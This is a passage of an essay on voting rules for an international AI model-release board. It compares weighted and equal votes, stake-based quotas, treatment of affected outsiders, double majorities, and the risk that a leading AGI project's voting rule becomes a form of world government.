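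A charter could remove the incentive to exaggerate by using the weighted median instead. The board would order the stated delays from shortest to longest and choose the one at which the running total of votes passes one half. Here that is B's 4 months, and D could not change it by asking for 24. But the same coalitions win under the median as under a simple majority. If every ordering of the members' preferences is equally likely, A sets the delay half the time and B, C and D each set it a sixth of the time, so B again has no more power than D.

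## Should control over releases follow stake?

Even if drafters could match power to stake exactly, they would need a reason to do so. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that people should have power in proportion to their stakes in a decision, rather than the equal power that democracy is usually taken to mean. They define a person's stake as how much the decision affects their interests, which include everything that makes a life flourish and not just money. Feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to give someone a stake in it. On this view, equal votes suit a national election because citizens' stakes are roughly equal.

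Part of their argument is about respect. If people whom a decision barely affects can outvote those whose lives it may change, the rule treats those with more at stake badly, even though everyone has one vote. They also argue that people have more autonomy when they have more say over what affects them most, and that votes in proportion to stakes produce the best results.

### Votes in proportion to stake

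Suppose that if the board approves a release, each member who favours it gains an amount equal to its stake, and each member who opposes it loses an amount equal to its stake. If the board rejects the release, nothing changes. A release benefits the members as a whole exactly when the stakes in favour exceed the stakes against. So if members have votes equal to their stakes and vote for their own interests, a simple majority approves every release that raises their total welfare and no others. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, trace this link between welfare and weighted voting to several papers published or circulated between 2006 and 2014, one of them by Fleurbaey.

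On the four-member board, a quota of 51 therefore gives the best result in all sixteen voting patterns. B has no more power than D despite its larger stake, but that is not a flaw by this standard. With the other stakes at 45 and 20, B's extra 15 points never change whether total gains exceed total losses.

If members vote by coin toss, a rule's average total gain is half the sum of each member's stake multiplied by its Penrose–Banzhaf index. At a quota of 51, this is ½ × (45 × ¾ + 25 × ¼ + 20 × ¼ + 10 × ¼), or 23.75. The table compares this rule with others and uses the Shapley–Shubik index to measure the gap between power and stake.

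| Rule for the four-member board | Gap between power and stake | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Votes of 45, 25, 20 and 10, quota 51 | 0.23 | 23.75 |
| Votes of 44, 26, 20 and 10, quota 55 | 0.10 | 23.1 |
| A decides alone | 1.10 | 22.5 |
| One vote each, three needed | 0.40 | 18.75 |
| Votes by stake, quota drawn at random | 0 on average | 15.75 |

Of the rules that don't use a lottery, the second brings power closest to stake. But it rejects a release that A and D favour, even though they would gain 55 and the others would lose 45. The random quota matches power to stake perfectly on average but has the worst results, much worse even than letting A decide everything.

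Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that votes, rather than power indices, should follow stakes, but their arguments from respect and autonomy fit this conclusion less well on a small board. Suppose three members have stakes of 60, 20 and 20. The welfare-maximising rule makes the first a dictator, because its gain or loss always outweighs those of the other two combined. The other two have no power despite holding 40% of the stake, which conflicts with Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view that everyone with a stake should have some power. Someone who shares that view has a reason to raise the quota above 60 and accept a lower total gain.

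### When opponents lose more than supporters gain

A bad release may do more harm than a good one does good. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, allow for this kind of difference in a model of countries that vote through representatives. Suppose an opponent loses k times as much as a supporter with the same stake gains. If members with a share S of the total stake are in favour, the release is worthwhile when

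S > k × (1 − S), or S > k / (1 + k).

| k | Stake needed in favour | Who can approve a release on the four-member board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 50% | A with any other member, or B, C and D |
| 2 | More than 66.7% | A and B, or A, C and D |
| 5 | More than 83.3% | A, B and C |
| 10 | More than 90.9% | All four together |

The two-thirds rule in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" proposal is best if opponents of a decision lose twice what supporters gain. Barberà and Jackson apply the same reasoning to the Council of the European Union. The 73.9% threshold in the Nice Treaty of 2000 would be best if opponents lost about 3 times what supporters gained, and the 65% threshold in the draft constitution of 2003 would be best if they lost about 1.86 times as much. In their model, this ratio affects only the threshold, so the drafters can set the voting weights separately.

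The formula also gives a quota for withdrawing a model already in use. If the model harms its opponents k times as much as it benefits its supporters, the opponents should be able to withdraw it with more than 1/(1 + k) of the stake, or more than one-third when k is 2. A charter that required two-thirds for both approval and withdrawal would give the same harm less weight after a release than before it.

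Members may also differ in how much they could lose. *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”* (Azrieli, 2015) derives the best rule for this case. Each member gets votes equal to its expected gain from a decision it favours plus its expected loss from one it opposes, and the quota is the sum of those losses across all members. The table applies this rule to a case where D has invested little but could be badly harmed.

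| Member | Gain if it favours the release | Loss if it opposes the release | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45 | 90 | 30% |
| B | 25 | 25 | 50 | 16.7% |
| C | 20 | 20 | 40 | 13.3% |
| D | 10 | 110 | 120 | 40% |

The quota is 200 of the 300 votes. D has a veto because its loss of 110 would exceed the 90 that the other three could gain. If votes were proportional to investment and the quota were two-thirds, D would have no veto.

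### Honest votes and known stakes

Members have no reason to vote dishonestly once the charter has fixed the weights. Azrieli points out that a member never does worse by voting for the side it prefers, provided that nobody trades or buys votes. Members are tempted to lie earlier, when the drafters set the weights and every member would like to claim that it has a lot to lose.

The board cannot rely on asking members before each vote how much they care, because they would exaggerate. Azrieli and Kim show in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (2014) that when members choose between two options, have independent interests and cannot pay each other, a weighted majority rule produces the highest total welfare possible given the incentive to exaggerate. Basing the weights on investment has the practical advantage that an auditor can check it.

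Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that the drafters need to know only the size of each member's stake, so a vote is still needed to show which side it is on. This works fairly well for money but less well for harm, which is hard to estimate and changes from one model to the next. A model that is good at finding software flaws might threaten one member most, and a model that replaces office workers another. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would calculate new weights for every pair of options, but a charter with one set of weights can only use each member's average stake.

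If the drafters know the exact stakes, the rule is right for every pattern of votes, whether or not members tend to vote alike. If they know only the average stakes, Barberà and Jackson's result also requires that one country's preferences reveal nothing about another's. Members of a release board would read the same safety evaluations, so a "no" from a usually enthusiastic member could be a sign that the model would harm the others more than usual. The best rule would then have to consider who voted no as well as how many votes they had.

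Members might also disagree about the facts. A member that wrongly believes a model is safe may vote for a release that harms its own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that better-informed people may deserve more votes when everyone has the same interests and differs only in knowledge. When interests conflict, they want experts to influence the decision by persuading the voters. A release decision involves disagreements about facts and conflicts of interest. Publishing an independent evaluation before the vote would reduce the factual disagreements without giving the evaluators votes.

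### People outside the board

The assumption that only members gain or lose is much harder to defend. Suppose a release also harms outsiders by an amount E, on a scale where the members' stakes add up to 100. If opponents lose as much per point of stake as supporters gain, the release is worthwhile only when members with more than 50 + E/2 points support it. The quota should therefore be 70 when E is 40, and when E is 100 the board should reject even a release that every member wants.

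Outsiders may also benefit from a release. If they would gain 40, the board should approve it with the support of just over 30 points, so a high quota can deny them a valuable benefit. A quota can allow for the average effect on outsiders, but the same quota applies whether a release would badly harm them or help them. Only the members' votes could treat those releases differently, and only if members cared about outsiders or shared their interests.

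Investment is a poor measure of who could be harmed by an AI release. A shareholder can ordinarily lose no more than it paid for its shares, but if someone used a model to attack a hospital's computers, patients could die. Governments are better placed than investors to consider such harm because their own citizens face it. However, the nine founding countries of the "Intelsat for AGI" together have less than a tenth of the world's population.

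Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the number of votes a person gets on a decision should depend only on how much the decision affects that person's interests. They deny that having more money at stake necessarily means having stronger interests. A small group of poor people who would lose a place important to their traditional way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with a large sum invested.

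Their argument is partly an answer to the political theorists Goodin and Tanasoca, who object to giving people more votes because they have more material interests. Goodin and Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey instead measure stakes in a way that can give extra weight to the worst-off. Angell and Huseby reject this because they think votes on a decision should not be a tool for pursuing social justice. The theories disagree about how to count interests, but none of them treats money invested as an adequate measure. An investor has some claim to a say because it could lose money, but that claim is not proportional to the money when other people could lose much more.

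Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose trustees for people who cannot represent themselves, such as young children and future generations, chosen for being likely to take proper account of their interests. A release board could appoint a trustee for outsiders, but giving the trustee ordinary votes would be clumsy. If the trustee had 100 votes alongside the members' 100 and the quota were 101, it could block any release, but it could also approve one with only D's support. A separate power to block would protect outsiders without letting the trustee push through a release that most members opposed. The trustee might then be too cautious, since it would answer for harm but receive none of the profits.

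### Why states might accept weighted votes

For intergovernmental bodies, the case for weighted votes depends at least as much on who will join as on who has most at stake. Macé and Treibich (2021) find in *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* that when membership is voluntary, the best rule gives extra weight to the groups with the least incentive to cooperate. If nobody can enforce the body's decisions, some groups may also need a veto. These rules can favour weak members as well as strong ones, depending on who needs persuading. They also find a reason to guarantee smaller groups a minimum representation when groups differ only in population.

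On the four-member board, the strongest member, A, can be the hardest to attract. Suppose A could build the same models alone and decide on every release. With coin-toss voting, it would gain 22.5 on average alone, compared with 16.9 on the board at a quota of 51, so it has a reason to join only if its partners' money and skills make the project worth at least a third more to it. D, by contrast, gains 1.25 on average as a member and nothing as an outsider subject to A's decisions. To attract A, the others may have to give it more control than its stake justifies. That concession can be justified as a practical way to get A to join, but not by the proportionality principle, because A's advantage comes from its ability to do without the others.

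Forethought reports that in the decades after the Second World War, roughly 20% of international bodies used weighted voting, 45% used majority voting with equal votes, and 35% required unanimity. Developing countries led the opposition to weighted votes in the 1960s and 1970s. Some richer countries have accepted weighted votes even when they got little power, as Britain and the Netherlands did when they joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 3% and 1% of the votes. Forethought tentatively concludes that Western allies would accept weighted voting in an AI project, but cautions that states may tolerate it only in lending institutions or in bodies to which they contribute a lot of money.

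Weaker members have good reason to worry, because the welfare argument adds up gains and losses without requiring the winners to compensate the losers. If A and B always want early releases and C and D always want to wait, C and D lose every vote at a quota of 51 or 67. Forethought also lists lower compliance as a weakness of weighted voting. This could be dangerous in an AI consortium, where a member that kept losing might start a rival project, withhold chips or take less care to protect the shared model weights.

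### Other ways to allocate votes

Equal votes would stop rich members from dominating, but would give members with more at stake no extra say. Azrieli calls the resulting loss of welfare the price of "one person, one vote". On the four-member board, the average gain falls by 21%, from 23.75 to 18.75. When members are equally likely to favour a proposal and would lose as much as they could gain, the percentage loss is zero for equal stakes and rises as stakes become more unequal.

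Fleurbaey and Lojkine (2025), in *Optimal enfranchisement*, find that restricting the vote to those with the highest stakes can be best. If only A, B and C voted, with one vote each, the average gain would be 22.5, higher than if all four voted. But D would then have no say, and if stake were measured by investment, the excluded member could be the one most exposed to harm.

Votes by population make more sense if a model could harm people everywhere to a similar degree. Barberà and Jackson show that the right formula depends on how opinion divides within countries. Votes should be proportional to population if every country contains the same number of like-minded groups, but should grow roughly with the square root of population if the groups are the same size everywhere, so that larger countries contain more of them. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015)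 reach much the same conclusion for decisions of degree, although they aim for equal influence instead of maximum welfare. The election data that Gelman and colleagues analysed favour proportionality. With proportional votes, China and India would have far more votes than the United States if they joined, so the United States would have little reason to take part.

A *double majority* requires a proposal to pass by two measures. Under the Lisbon Treaty, most decisions of the Council of the European Union need the support of at least 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population. A release board could use investment and exposure to harm as its two measures. Suppose A, B, C and D have 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the exposure, and a release needs 51% by both measures. Any three members can then approve a release but no two can, so all four have equal power even though their stakes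 differ by both measures.

This rule passes only five of the sixteen voting patterns, compared with eight under a simple majority of investment, so it may reject some releases that would do more good than harm. Its advantage is that the drafters do not have to agree on how much money is equivalent to a given risk of death, as they would with a single set of weights. The World Bank's investment guarantee agency uses a simpler compromise. According to Forethought, it gives developed and developing countries, as groups, equal total votes.

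### Fixed votes and a possible world government

Any formula that updates automatically could become dangerous if AI changed the world very quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The project would decide what values its systems followed, and if those systems soon led to superintelligence, others might be unable to resist the project. A voting rule that members had adopted for model releases could then determine who governed the world.

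In that situation, votes by population would reward whichever country's population grew fastest, and Forethought thinks digital citizens or artificial wombs could make populations grow extremely fast. Equal votes for countries would give about 100 small states at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought therefore favours weighted votes that stay fixed, though it holds this view weakly and does not claim to have settled which arrangement is best overall.

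The argument against population votes applies to investment too. If AI made one country's economy grow much faster than the others, and members could buy more votes, that country could buy control. Any scheme in which voting shares stay on sale has this problem, including Bostrom's Open Global Investment. Fixed votes prevent it, but they would no longer match stakes once those changed. Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights could become very disproportionate and recommends an interim arrangement that members must renegotiate. The old weights would need to expire on a set date, because otherwise the members that benefited from them could refuse to agree on new ones.

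Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to a project that all countries govern, partly because the United States would probably reject the latter. It says that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while extending representation to all eight billion adds only one or two more. Counting in orders of magnitude makes sense if the aim is a diversity of moral views, since each extra million people probably adds fewer new ones. It makes much less sense if the aim is protection from harm, which matters equally for each person, because a coalition representing a hundred million would leave out almost 99% of humanity.

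Forethought wants countries outside the project to receive major benefits and credible reassurances that it will not violate their sovereignty, but little formal power if they are authoritarian. Such reassurances would be weak if members could vote to withdraw them. These countries would be safer if they held something the project needed, such as part of the chip supply chain or some of the keys required to decrypt the model weights.
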